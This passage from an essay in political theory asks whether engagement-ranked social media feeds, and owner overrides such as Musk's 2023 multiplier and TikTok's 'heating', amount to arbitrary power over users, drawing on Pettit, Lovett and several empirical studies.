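In an earlier version of the paper, Milli and colleagues report that 62% of the political tweets in Twitter's ranked timeline expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological one. Of the ranked political tweets, 46% expressed hostility towards the tweet author's political opponents, compared with 38% of the chronological ones. The ranked tweets also made readers angrier and left them feeling worse about the other side. They made readers slightly happier too, so the ranking seems to have favoured strong feelings in general, though anger rose most.

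Overall, participants wanted the ranked tweets barely more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. They wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political ones, by 0.18 standard deviations.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the ranked timeline. If time spent were a good guide to what people want, they should have clearly preferred that timeline when asked. But a system that makes predictions about each user from a lot of data barely did better than sorting by time, and it did worse on political tweets, which are more plausibly covered by the basic liberties than most tweets are. This doesn't show that engagement ranking fills people's timelines with things they hate.

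The audit has limits. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, they answered questions about some twenty tweets in a row, and the researchers looked only at the top of each timeline at one point in time. A defender of revealed preference could also say that the survey answers are unreliable, because people may not like to admit that they enjoy conflict. The next part of the study gives some reason to doubt that explanation.

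### Ranking by what people say

Milli and colleagues used the answers to build a third timeline. For each participant, they scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want to, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. These tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in Twitter's ranking, were less partisan, and made people happier.

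It was also more one-sided. Partisan tweets fell mostly because it dropped tweets by the reader's opponents, and hostility fell mostly because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. People who wanted to look good to researchers would probably have rejected those attacks too.

Twitter's engagement ranking showed people more from their political opponents than the chronological timeline did (16% of political tweets, compared with 11%). A company that gave people what they asked for might therefore make political debate more insular. Pettit's test for a private party doesn't determine whether that would be bad. Someone may want to read their allies being rude about their opponents, and a feed that shows them this can pass the test without benefiting public life.

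The side effect may be avoidable. Many tweets tied because people had only three possible answers. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the timeline satisfied people's stated wishes just as well, contained much less hostility and no longer favoured their own side. The researchers also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter for engagement, whereas a platform could search millions of posts for civil ones by political opponents. But it would still have to choose a rule for breaking ties, and in this study that choice considerably changed the timeline's politics.

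### Which clicks count

A newer study compares X's ranking with people's values instead of their opinions of particular posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024 for *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They asked participants about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and the preservation of nature, and used a language model to judge which values each post in the participants' feeds expressed. They measured how well the participants' values matched those in the posts, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (exactly the same).

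Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well (0.30). But among those posts, X's algorithm was more likely to promote values that ran slightly against the user's own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study Republicans had a very slight match. So on average, the ranking slightly weakened the match that people had achieved by choosing whom to follow.

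Likes and reposts do not seem to explain this, because people in both parties mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values. Replies hardly matched Republicans' values and ran slightly against Democrats', perhaps because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement recorded, but according to code that Twitter published in 2023, its ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect that when users argue with posts they dislike, the algorithm shows them more of the same. They have not tested this directly, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

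Stanford University (2026) announced that the study had found users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. This overstates the figures, which show a similar pattern for Democrats' replies but the opposite for likes and reposts.

The difference between likes and replies is a serious problem for the revealed-preference defence, because clicks don't show a single preference that a company could follow. Changing the weight on replies can reorder a feed while the user's behaviour stays the same, as with Facebook's points for comments. Somebody at the company therefore has to decide which part of that behaviour counts as showing what the user wants.

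### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Better weights might help, but even a company that wanted only to make its users happy could go wrong by relying on engagement. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest eats nearly all of them. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped somebody would take the bowl away.

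Their model treats each user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and if an item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and takes into account how hard it will be to stop. The model has four main quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as it is still interested.
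- W is the value of what the user could have done instead in the time that one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants more.
- p is the chance that an item tempts the impulsive self into the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit then has two parts. The first lasts for as long as the reflective self is interested, which is 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the user gains v − W from each. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going, for p/(1 − p) items on average. The user gets nothing from these and loses W each time. Adding the two parts gives:

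length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the welfare from a visit would be negative, the user stays away.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The reflective self wants 10 items on average and gains 0.5 from each, so a visit without temptation is worth 5. Now suppose the company makes its items more tempting but no better.

| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted items | Items per visit | User's welfare |
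|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9, if the user came | 0 | 0 (a visit would be worth −4) |

As p rises from 0 to 0.8, engagement goes up by 40% and the user loses four-fifths of the benefit. The company sees only the third column, so the change looks like a success until the user suddenly quits.

The company could also have reached 14 items by making its content interesting for longer. If q rises to 13/14 and p stays at 0, the user wants all 14 items and welfare rises to 7. The company can't tell from the length of visits alone whether it has raised the user's welfare from 5 to 7 or cut it from 5 to 1.

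Some temptation can benefit users when more tempting items are also more valuable. If each item's value rises by 0.4 times p in the same example, welfare peaks at 6 when p is 0.5. Beyond that, welfare falls while engagement keeps growing.

The model is also a reply to the claim that the market forces companies to serve their users. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, if a company can change only the moreishness of its items, engagement is highest when the user gets no benefit from the visit. The user's ability to leave is an outside constraint on the company, but it only stops the company from making a visit worse than no visit. In the example, 5 units of welfare are available, and the user gets none of them despite being able to leave.

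This theory explains how engagement and welfare can diverge, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones. Someone who has spent a happy hour on silly videos might feel guilty afterwards only because they think they should. But Pettit makes a similar assumption when he counts the interests that a person is ready to avow.

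### How much use people would rather do without

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) estimates how much of their social media use people would give up on reflection. The brief draws on the economists' 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and their web browsers.

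The researchers offered a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, and six weeks after the payments ended it still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group. Using social media today therefore seems to make people use it more later. The researchers also let randomly chosen participants set themselves daily time limits, which took effect the next day. Without being paid to, 89% set limits, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks.

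Even on a revealed-preference view, the limits are evidence of what people want, because setting a limit is a choice and people were willing to pay for it. Their behaviour showed that they wanted both to keep scrolling and to have something stop them.

The limits also resemble Andrea's arrangement with Bob over the key to the alcohol cupboard. Some participants could override a limit at once, others had to wait for up to 20 minutes, and others could not extend it that day. In each case the app interfered with them on terms they had set, unlike a feed that keeps them scrolling past the time they meant to stop.

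Allcott and colleagues combine these results with an economic model to estimate that people would use social media an average of 48 minutes a day less (31%) if they had no self-control problems. The estimated reduction was more than 100 minutes a day for 13% of participants and less than 10 minutes for 22%. For the 22%, engagement was probably a fair guide to how much they wanted to use the apps.

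People can want to use a platform less and still value it. The same brief puts the cost of this overuse at about $20 billion a year for American users, but cites estimates that a single platform can be worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to them. The participants were also volunteers who answered Facebook advertisements during the pandemic, and the researchers guided them through setting their limits. However, reweighting the sample to look more like the American population raised the estimate.

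More importantly, the experiment measured all use of these apps, so it does not isolate the effect of ranking. People can also lose an evening to a chronological feed or a web browser. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) comes closer to isolating the recommender's effect, with a field experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Some users received an incentive to switch off personalisation for four weeks. Afterwards they used Douyin less than the comparison group, said they worked or studied more efficiently, and had a lower opinion of the app. Personalisation may therefore cause some of the use that people would rather do without.

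*Just One More Clip* (Bao, 2025) gives a more recent estimate for short videos, based on an 80-episode drama on an American mobile platform, with episodes of about a minute each. Viewers unlocked episodes with tokens, which were much cheaper in bulk. According to slides by Bao (2026), a $4.99 package paid for about 8 episodes and a $29.99 package for about 82. Anyone who meant to watch the whole drama should have bought a large package, so Bao takes a small purchase as a sign that the viewer planned to stop soon. On this measure, paying viewers intended to watch for 28 minutes and watched for 51, or 82% more.

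Viewers might have been cautious, buying a small package to find out whether they liked the drama. Bao tested this by calculating how much they would have saved or lost by replacing a $4.99 package with a $9.99 one. Before episode 40, the larger package would have cost them money on average, so caution made sense. Between episodes 40 and 70, it would have saved them money, though only 20 or 30 cents for much of that period. People who had watched half the drama presumably knew whether they liked it.

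Bao attributes the result to the short length of the episodes. If temptation lasts several minutes and each decision covers only one, the viewer is still tempted at every decision. The estimate of how long temptation lasts rose from 6.6 minutes in 2025 to 11.2 in the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026), but both are much longer than an episode. The 82% shouldn't be read as an estimate for TikTok, because no recommender ranks the episodes of a drama, and a drama's plot gives people a reason to continue that a feed of unrelated clips does not.

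The slides also contain evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always push a company towards what its users want. In Bao's simulation, removing the $4.99 package would have made the average user 46 cents better off but cut the platform's profit by $1.31 per user, so a platform subject only to commercial pressure would have kept it.

### Interests and opinions

Pettit's test covers people's opinions as well as their interests, and engagement ranking tracks interests better than opinions. Someone who keeps watching gardening videos probably likes gardening, so their viewing history is useful evidence of that interest. Engagement is a worse guide when people's reactions differ from their judgment, as when they argue with a stranger or stay up later than they meant to.

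Engagement also doesn't measure interest in posts that people never saw, since a user who missed the neighbour's notice about the library did not decide against reading it.

The models that rank the feed don't take users' opinions about how it should work as input. A user might think that neighbours' posts should come before strangers', that the number of comments shouldn't matter, or that a platform shouldn't promote insults even to people who will click on them, but can't express any of this by clicking. If the user ignores an insulting post, the models learn that this user seldom responds to such posts, but not that the user objects to the rule that put it there. A reply complaining about the post counts as engagement.

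Asking people about individual posts only partly solves this, because their opinion of a rule can differ from their reactions to the cases it covers. Milli and colleagues cite research in which American adults thought that platforms amplify hostile content and should not. But when their own participants judged tweets one at a time, the resulting timeline kept tweets attacking the other side. These were different groups of people, but one person could easily hold both views, just as someone can enjoy driving fast and vote for a speed limit.

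Many platforms adjust their rankings using surveys about individual posts or buttons for seeing less of something. Engagement still carries the most weight, partly because people answer surveys far less often than they click. The company also decides what to ask and how much the answers count, as Facebook did when it surveyed people about the points its ranking gave to comments. Users would have a say in the ranking rule only if they could answer a question about the rule itself and the company had to act on the answer.

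### A better objective, freely adopted

A company could do much better than this if it wanted to. Northwestern University (2026) describes a ranking that gave less prominence to people who post constantly and to posts likely to be toxic, and more to posts likely to start a constructive conversation. Researchers compared it with an engagement-based ranking and a chronological feed over two months. The new ranking reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

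In 2023 Twitter's owner, Elon Musk, said that the platform should optimise for "unregretted true human user minutes", Gizmodo reported, and he polled users on whether their feeds had improved. The objective sounds like the reflective self's, and in the model's terms it would count the 10 items the user wanted but not the 4 that followed. But in January 2024 Musk was promoting a graph of total time on the platform, which includes time that people regret. That total had reached a weekly average of 360.7 billion seconds, according to Robison (2024). A year later, in a post quoted by Social Media Today, Musk returned to the earlier goal and conceded that negative posts were increasing the time people spent on X but not the unregretted time. By January 2026, the company had rebuilt its ranking around a model that estimates what is relevant to users from their engagement history, as LexisNexis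 reported.

These statements don't strictly contradict one another. A company could use people's past engagement to predict what they will regret, and it could publish one figure while ranking by another. But Musk didn't need anyone's permission to announce the goal, users had no way to hold him to it, and the poll did not bind him.

Suppose instead that two companies sincerely adopt the better objective. Both could run the feed from the example that keeps users for 14 items and leaves them with a welfare of 1, but both choose the one that keeps users for 10 items and leaves them with a welfare of 5. The first company chooses it because its chief executive has read Kleinberg and colleagues and feels bad about the extra 4 items, and the second because a body that answers to its users would stop it from running any other feed. Users of both companies get the same feed and are equally satisfied.

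When advertising revenue falls, only the first company can get its users to watch 40% more by the end of the week. Facebook faced a milder version of this choice over posts that users considered bad for the world, and chose the option that didn't reduce visits. But Pettit's point applies even in a good year, because the first company's users still depend on the chief executive's goodwill, as the kind master's slaves depend on his.

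The first company might reply that breaking its promise would damage its reputation. Pettit allows that social pressure can sometimes be a real check. But that pressure would work here only if outsiders noticed the change, and they would find it hard to tell an app that has become more tempting from one that has become more interesting. The company's own staff couldn't tell them apart from how long people stayed.

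A better reply is that serving people well may be profitable. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make people more likely to keep coming back. If so, competition might be an outside force that pushes companies towards a better objective, but only as far as is profitable, and users would still have no say in choosing that objective.

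Some republicans would object to comparing feeds with people's wishes at all. *What counts as arbitrary power?* (2012) argues, against Pettit, that whether power is arbitrary depends on procedure rather than substance. On this view, Milli's audit matters less, because a feed that matched everyone's wishes perfectly could still be under arbitrary control. The first company would fail on this view too, since no procedure stops its chief executive from changing the ranking on a whim.

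## When owners override the ranking: X and TikTok

In February 2023 Twitter's engineers rewrote part of its ranking within a day because the owner's posts were doing badly. A month earlier, *Forbes* had reported that TikTok's staff could pick a video and decide how many views it would get. In both cases staff overrode predicted engagement, so neither company could defend the result by saying that users had chosen it through their clicks.

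### A multiplier for one account

On Sunday 12 February, Elon Musk and President Joe Biden both tweeted their support for the Philadelphia Eagles in the Super Bowl. Twitter counted nearly 29 million views of Biden's tweet and just over 9.1 million of Musk's, which he then deleted. According to *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, Musk flew back to the San Francisco Bay Area that night to demand an explanation. His deputies told the engineers that they would all lose their jobs if they did not fix the problem, and about 80 people worked on it.

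By Monday afternoon, Twitter had deployed code that boosted Musk's tweets by a factor of 1,000. His tweets also bypassed the filters that normally select posts and the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed. The code, which staff called a "power user multiplier", applied only to Musk.

An invented example shows how such a multiplier could affect the ranking. Suppose the models predict that a user will hardly ever respond to Musk, so his tweet scores 0.002, while a friend's post scores 0.5. Multiplying Musk's score by 1,000 raises it to 2 and puts his tweet first. The friend's post would rank first only if the multiplier were below 250, or if the user were less than a quarter as likely to respond to Musk as the models predict. At 1,000, the user's own behaviour has almost no effect on which post ranks first.

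People who opened the app that Monday, including millions who did not follow Musk, found a dozen or more of his tweets and replies. If the neighbour's notice about the library vote had been in fiftieth place, twelve extra posts above it would have pushed it to sixty-second, and a user who stops after sixty posts would have missed it.

Musk joked about the flood with a picture of a woman labelled "Elon's tweets" force-feeding milk to another labelled "Twitter". He also asked people to wait while the company adjusted its algorithm. On Tuesday, Platformer reported that the factor had come down but that a boost remained. *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a ‘disgruntled employee’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that by Friday Musk was calling the report "bogus" and saying Twitter would sue the "disgruntled employee" he blamed for it. In a tweet reproduced in Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own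 tweets prioritized out of jealousy*, he wrote that six months of data on his likes and views showed the claim was false, though he admitted to a brief bug.

The evidence for a boost is good. Platformer had internal documents as well as interviews, and users could see the flood of Musk's posts. The exact factor is less certain, because Platformer's reporting is the only source for it. Musk's six months of data would be weak evidence if he relied on an average, because tripling his views on three days out of 180 would raise the average by only about 3%.

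A better defence of Musk is that the system may have had a fault to repair. Platformer reported that some engineers estimated it was showing his tweets only about half as often as it should. But this code gave him an advantage nobody else had, whereas a repair would have scored his tweets the same way as everyone else's.

Milli and colleagues collected the data for their audit of Twitter's timeline that same month, so some of what they measured as engagement ranking may have been the boost to Musk's posts. The boost's share was probably small, since the surge in his posts seems to have been worst on one day.

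Later studies of X compared whole feeds, which is a poor way to detect an override. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in the summer of 2023, but this could have resulted from predicted engagement, an added rule, or both.

For Pettit, Twitter's users were no freer on the Saturday before the game than on the Monday after it, because Musk already had standby control of their feeds. The episode is evidence of how readily he could use that control, since he needed less than a day and nobody outside the company had to agree.

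### Heating at TikTok

TikTok's staff call their method "heating". An employee enters the number of views a video should get, and the system delivers them, according to The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral*. Emily Baker-White, who broke the story for *Forbes*, explained in Fox 5 New York's *TikTok admits employees bypass algorithm to promote some videos* that she had spoken to six current and former employees of TikTok and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, and obtained internal documents.

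TikTok confirmed the practice. A spokesperson quoted by Deseret News said that the company promoted some videos to add variety and to introduce celebrities and emerging creators. The spokesperson also said that only a few people, all based in the United States, could approve videos for promotion there, and that promoted videos made up about 0.002% of the videos in people's main feeds. But in the documents, heated videos made up 1% to 2% of the videos seen each day, 500 to 1,000 times that share.

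Both figures could be right if one is a share of videos and the other a share of views. Suppose TikTok carries 100,000 videos and staff heat two of them, or 0.002%. If the ordinary videos get 100 views each and the heated ones 75,000 each, the heated videos account for about 1.5% of all views. The company's figure may also have covered only the United States. The share of views is more useful to someone who wants to know how much of their own viewing TikTok's staff had arranged.

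The claims about how staff used heating are less certain, because they rest on *Forbes*'s sources. They said that TikTok heated videos to draw influencers and brands into partnerships, and that some employees heated videos by people close to them. One such video got more than three million views. If they are right, TikTok's limits on who could approve a video did not work very well.

Members of Congress asked whether TikTok had heated content about members of the Biden administration, members of Congress, governors, state attorneys general, or political activists on the left or right. TikTok answered "No" in its *Responses to Additional Questions for the Record* (2023). The denial carries some weight because a false answer to Congress would be a serious risk for a company already facing a ban, but TikTok gave no data that an outsider could check.

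The denial also covers only the past, and a system that can guarantee three million views to an employee's friend can do the same for a candidate for governor.

Heating also misleads people about why they are seeing a video. eMarketer's *TikTok heating revelation suggests the platform isn’t as algorithmically driven* (2023) points out that a heated video is in the feed because the platform wants it to get more views, and asks whether TikTok could label such videos as it labels sponsored ones. A label would correct the false impression that the system had picked the video for the viewer, but TikTok's staff would still decide which videos to heat.

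### New owners for TikTok in the United States

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control of the app's American operation. Lawmakers feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. The law let TikTok continue if the president found that a sale had ended foreign control and that it ruled out any continuing operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm.

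Under a deal completed in January 2026, a new company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, now runs the American feed (USDS stands for US Data Security). Three managing investors, Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati firm MGX, hold 45% of the company, according to *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a legal opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the legal limit of 20%. The board has seven directors, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026), and the Office of Legal Counsel adds that most are American. The chief executive, Adam Presser, and the chief security officer, Will Farrell, both came from TikTok, according to Cloudwards' *ByteDance Announces U.S. TikTok Deal; Creation of American TikTok Joint Venture*.

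The venture decides what content to allow and is retraining the recommender only on American users' data. Retraining changes the models' predictions, such as how likely a viewer in Ohio is to finish a given video, but not the weight each prediction gets in the ranking. The venture presumably now chooses those weights.

It is less clear how far ByteDance has withdrawn. According to Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026), the existing TikTok companies keep advertising, marketing and online sales. Trivium's analysts could not tell from the announcement who owned the algorithm. Fortune (2026) expected ByteDance to keep earning meaningful revenue from the business. So ByteDance still has a reason to want Americans to spend a long time on TikTok, even if another company now ranks the videos.

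In a lawsuit filed in March 2026 in the federal appeals court in Washington, investors in TikTok's competitors claim that the separation is mostly nominal. Their lawyer, Brendan Ballou, then asked in the *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) to add a former TikTok employee under a pseudonym. The employee alleges that the American company still has a deep working relationship with ByteDance. The government planned to ask the court to dismiss the case. The allegations come from people with an interest in the outcome, though one of them worked at TikTok.

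The official account is not much better supported. In its opinion of 16 July 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the venture is independent and that federal employees may use TikTok on government devices. It took the important facts from a letter by the venture's own chief lawyer, so the opinion is poor evidence of what happens inside the venture. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocked the office for holding that a company ByteDance partly owns is not "owned" by ByteDance, but the office has a reasonable case that in company law ownership often means control.

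Outside experts are to audit the venture's data privacy and cybersecurity, and Oracle is to review the app's software. The security programme will follow standards, listed by Chain Store Age, for keeping information and systems safe. A recommender could meet these standards and still bury every post about a library vote. Oracle is one of the venture's owners, so users may wonder how hard it will look for faults that benefit the owners.

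In its July opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel still described the retraining as under way and did not report which kinds of video had gained or lost reach. An American who noticed a different mix of videos this year could not tell from these assurances whether the models had learned something new or someone had changed a weight by hand.

Pettit could see some improvement here. If the Chinese government could once have used ByteDance to alter what Americans saw, and no longer can, the law has removed one possible master. Many users would say they wanted this. But the users have not gained any control over the venture, so they are still subject to its owners' power, even though ByteDance has had to sell most of its stake.

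### Power that follows rules

Recommenders seem easier to defend under the procedural account of arbitrary power held by Frank Lovett, the political theorist who wrote *What counts as arbitrary power?*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, power is non-arbitrary when it is reliably constrained by "effective rules, procedures, or goals that are common knowledge" to everyone concerned. The rules need not serve the interests of the people under them.

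Lovett's rules have to constrain whoever holds the power, but a recommender's ranking formula constrains only the software. Before that Monday in February 2023, Twitter's formula gave Musk's tweets no special multiplier, but it didn't constrain him, because it lasted only until he objected to it. Lovett wrote in 2010 that the powerful can't even reduce domination by regulating themselves, so he probably wouldn't count a rule that the owner can rewrite alone as a constraint.

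The formulas also fail Pettit's requirement of common knowledge. Users did not know about the multiplier until Platformer reported it, or about heating until *Forbes* did.

A company might instead appeal to the word "goals". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, which has wide discretion but must answer for how it pursues publicly known aims. Everyone roughly knows that social media companies want engagement, and that goal may limit what they can do with a feed, but nobody can hold them to it. Musk dropped the goal for his own tweets, and TikTok's staff could drop it for any video they liked.

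Publishing the formula would therefore help only if something also made the owner follow it. If a court had required X to give thirty days' notice of any change, Musk could not have changed the code on Monday in response to a bad Sunday. Lovett would count that as a real constraint, though a limited one, since Musk could still have had his multiplier by the middle of March.

The two philosophers disagree about a rule that binds the owner but favours him. Lovett imagines a powerful group that has been ruling others directly and without constraint. The others are too weak to challenge its position, so they ask only that it write its privileges down and let independent judges enforce them. The group agrees, because the rules will benefit it anyway. Lovett thinks this reduces domination, even though the rules don't express the will of the weaker groups.

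The equivalent for X would be a published, legally binding rule that always puts the owner's posts first and lets him change nothing else.

| The ranking rule | Lovett | Pettit |
|---|---|---|
| Secret, and the owner can change it overnight | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| Published, but the owner can change it overnight | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| Published, and a court enforces thirty days' notice of changes | Less arbitrary | Still arbitrary, unless the delay gives users some control |
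| Published, and a court enforces it, but it puts the owner's posts first | Not arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| Published and enforced, on terms that users control | Not arbitrary | Not arbitrary |

Lovett has a point about the fourth row. Users would know whose posts were at the top and could scroll past them. The neighbour could be sure that the owner would not take a dislike to library notices. They would be much better off than Twitter's users were in February 2023, and a theory of domination ought to reflect the difference.

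However, Lovett's view has an uncomfortable consequence, which he accepted in his earlier work. Even racial segregation in the American South or apartheid in South Africa might cease to be domination if the authorities kept strictly to explicit rules. On his view, they would still be oppressive, but for some other reason. Pettit's view seems better here, since people still appear to have masters if they can't change the rules they live under and others wrote those rules to benefit themselves. By 2022 Lovett had partly changed his position and held that any public constraint on one group's ability to frustrate another's choices might help, which leaves more room for partial improvements.

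The American law on TikTok shows why Pettit asks for *effective* rules. Congress passed it, the Supreme Court upheld it, and its January 2025 deadline was well known. TikTok went offline for several hours. On his first day in office, President Donald Trump then signed an order to keep it running, as The Times of Israel's *TikTok finalizes deal to create US entity and retrain algorithm, avoiding ban* recounts, and the government did not enforce the ban for about a year. A rule that one official can suspend does not constrain a company very reliably, and it may give the company a strong reason to please that official.

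### Advertisers, staff and public anger

An owner could reply that this exaggerates his freedom, because advertisers can leave, staff can resign or talk to reporters, and users can complain or move to rival platforms. Pettit accepts that social pressure can sometimes be a sufficient check. Whether it is sufficient here depends on how reliable these pressures are and whose interests they serve.

Advertisers have the most obvious leverage over a company that depends on advertising revenue. They can punish an owner whose conduct embarrasses them, but their aim is to reach customers in a respectable setting. At TikTok, if *Forbes*'s sources were right, heating was meant to please brands, among others. A brand promised more views would have had no reason to object to the override.

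Staff have more direct access to the ranking system. About a week before the Super Bowl, one of Twitter's two remaining principal engineers told Musk that his views were falling partly because people were less interested in him. Musk fired the engineer, according to Platformer. The other engineers then built the multiplier because they feared losing their jobs. They could probably have stopped him by refusing together, but they, like Musk, were not accountable to Twitter's users.

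Staff can more easily tell someone. Without leaks, the public would probably not have known about the multiplier or heating. Both companies made leaking more dangerous. Musk threatened to sue. At TikTok, employees looking for the source of earlier leaks had accessed Baker-White's user data between July and October 2022, including her IP address (a number that identifies an internet connection). They compared it with their colleagues' addresses. TikTok called this a "Misguided Effort" by four former employees, carried out without the lawyers' knowledge, and said it had found no access to her data since. Even so, employees would have had reason to be nervous about talking to a reporter.

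Politicians can demand answers from TikTok, as Congress did about heating. But the people listed in Congress's question were mostly politicians and their staff, and Congress did not ask there whether TikTok had heated one shopkeeper's videos and not a competitor's.

Public anger is the most promising of these restraints because it comes from users. They complained when Musk's tweets filled their feeds, and within about a day Twitter lowered the multiplier. If users could always count on such a response, Lovett might see it as a public constraint, and Pettit as a small amount of control.

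But users could complain only because a dozen tweets from Musk were easy to notice. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts up and down people's feeds, most participants didn't notice. Twitter responded to the complaints by making the boost smaller, which also made it harder to see.

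## Whether users can leave or choose another feed: a deactivation experiment and Bluesky

When Elon Musk's tweets flooded Twitter feeds in February 2023, users who disliked them could have closed their accounts immediately and joined another network for free. Defenders of the platforms could argue that this settles the matter. Unlike a slave, a user can leave, so nobody has to live under the company's power, however freely it reorders its posts.

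This argument is better than the one that users accepted the terms of service. A doorkeeper who can shut any door in a building matters much less if there is an equally good building across the street. So the argument depends on what a user would lose by leaving and whether they would be better placed afterwards.

### Masters and markets

Pettit has some sympathy for the argument. In a short passage of *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a trader who loses customers because a rival cuts prices. The trader can cut prices too, so Pettit sees no "permanent exposure to interference", provided the two don't differ greatly in bargaining power. He later said that workers in a well-functioning labour market would likewise not be at the mercy of any particular master, because they could work for someone else.

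The political theorist Robert Taylor builds a broader theory on these remarks in *Republicanism and Markets*, using divorce as his model. A husband who knows his wife can leave is more likely to listen to her complaints, so the right to leave can protect her even if she never uses it. Taylor thinks competition and easy exit can limit arbitrary power as well as elections or oversight can, and sometimes better.

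*Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* (2019) argues that Pettit is complacent. It argues that if people are unfree whenever someone could interfere with them arbitrarily, then the spread of markets has put most people in the world in the position of slaves. It also criticises Pettit for treating a market as a series of two-party dealings, although each deal depends on the economy and political institutions around it.

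The comparison with slaves seems overdone, since a trader, unlike a slave, can respond in kind. But Pettit's proviso about bargaining power makes it hard for him to be complacent about platforms. A user can't respond in kind to a new ranking, and losing one user makes almost no difference to a company with two billion. The complaint about two-party dealings is also serious for social media, because much of what a user would lose by leaving depends on friends who had no part in the deal between the user and the company.

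### What students would charge to leave

In the summer of 2023, Bursztyn, Handel and two other economists tried to measure that loss by asking American college students about deactivating their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks. The main samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Their paper, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, came out in 2024, and the *American Economic Review* published the final version in December 2025.

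The researchers asked each user how much they would need to be paid to leave if everyone else at their university stayed. Then they asked how much each user would need if the other participating students were also offered money to leave. Finally, they asked users to choose between switching off all the participants' accounts, including their own, and leaving them all on.

Students accepted or refused a series of offers until the researchers had narrowed each student's price for leaving to a range of $20. A computer would then draw a payment at random, and a student whose price was below it would leave and receive the full payment. Students therefore gained nothing by exaggerating their price and could lose a deal they wanted.

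In the last step, the researchers asked students who had chosen to switch off everyone's accounts whether they would still do so if offered money to leave the accounts on. The amount they turned down showed how much they were willing to give up. The researchers told them that the other students would each receive the amount they required, so that concern for classmates wouldn't hold anyone back.

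| Average for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when others have also been asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Payment needed to switch everyone off | −$24 | −$6 |
| Users who would switch everyone off without being paid | 60% | 46% |

The minus signs mean that users would, on average, have paid to have everyone's accounts deactivated. Most would have required payment to deactivate only their own, yet 60% of the TikTok users would have deactivated the whole group's accounts, including their own, without payment. The result for Instagram is weaker. Its average is slightly negative because some users disliked it intensely, but the median user would still have required about $10 to accept everyone's deactivation. Students who did not use TikTok would have paid more than those who did, an average of $65, to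 get their classmates off it.

When the researchers asked a simpler survey question, whether students would prefer to live in a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes, which reverses the order of the two platforms. Wishing for a world without TikTok goes further than wishing for four weeks without it on campus, which may explain the lower figure for TikTok but not the higher one for Instagram. It seems safe to conclude that a large minority of each platform's users, and perhaps a majority, would rather it did not exist.

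There are other reasons for caution. The researchers told students that the mass switch-off would go ahead if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. They never recruited enough to run it, and they admit that their instructions may have bordered on deception. Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of recruiting enough students at 45%, so many seem to have taken the prospect seriously. But only one student, chosen at random, would have decided for everyone, so a student who didn't expect to be chosen could express annoyance with TikTok at little risk.

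Only 46% of the Instagram users the researchers approached agreed to take part. Of those who agreed, 57% preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who refused, so the main results probably overstate how many students feel this way.

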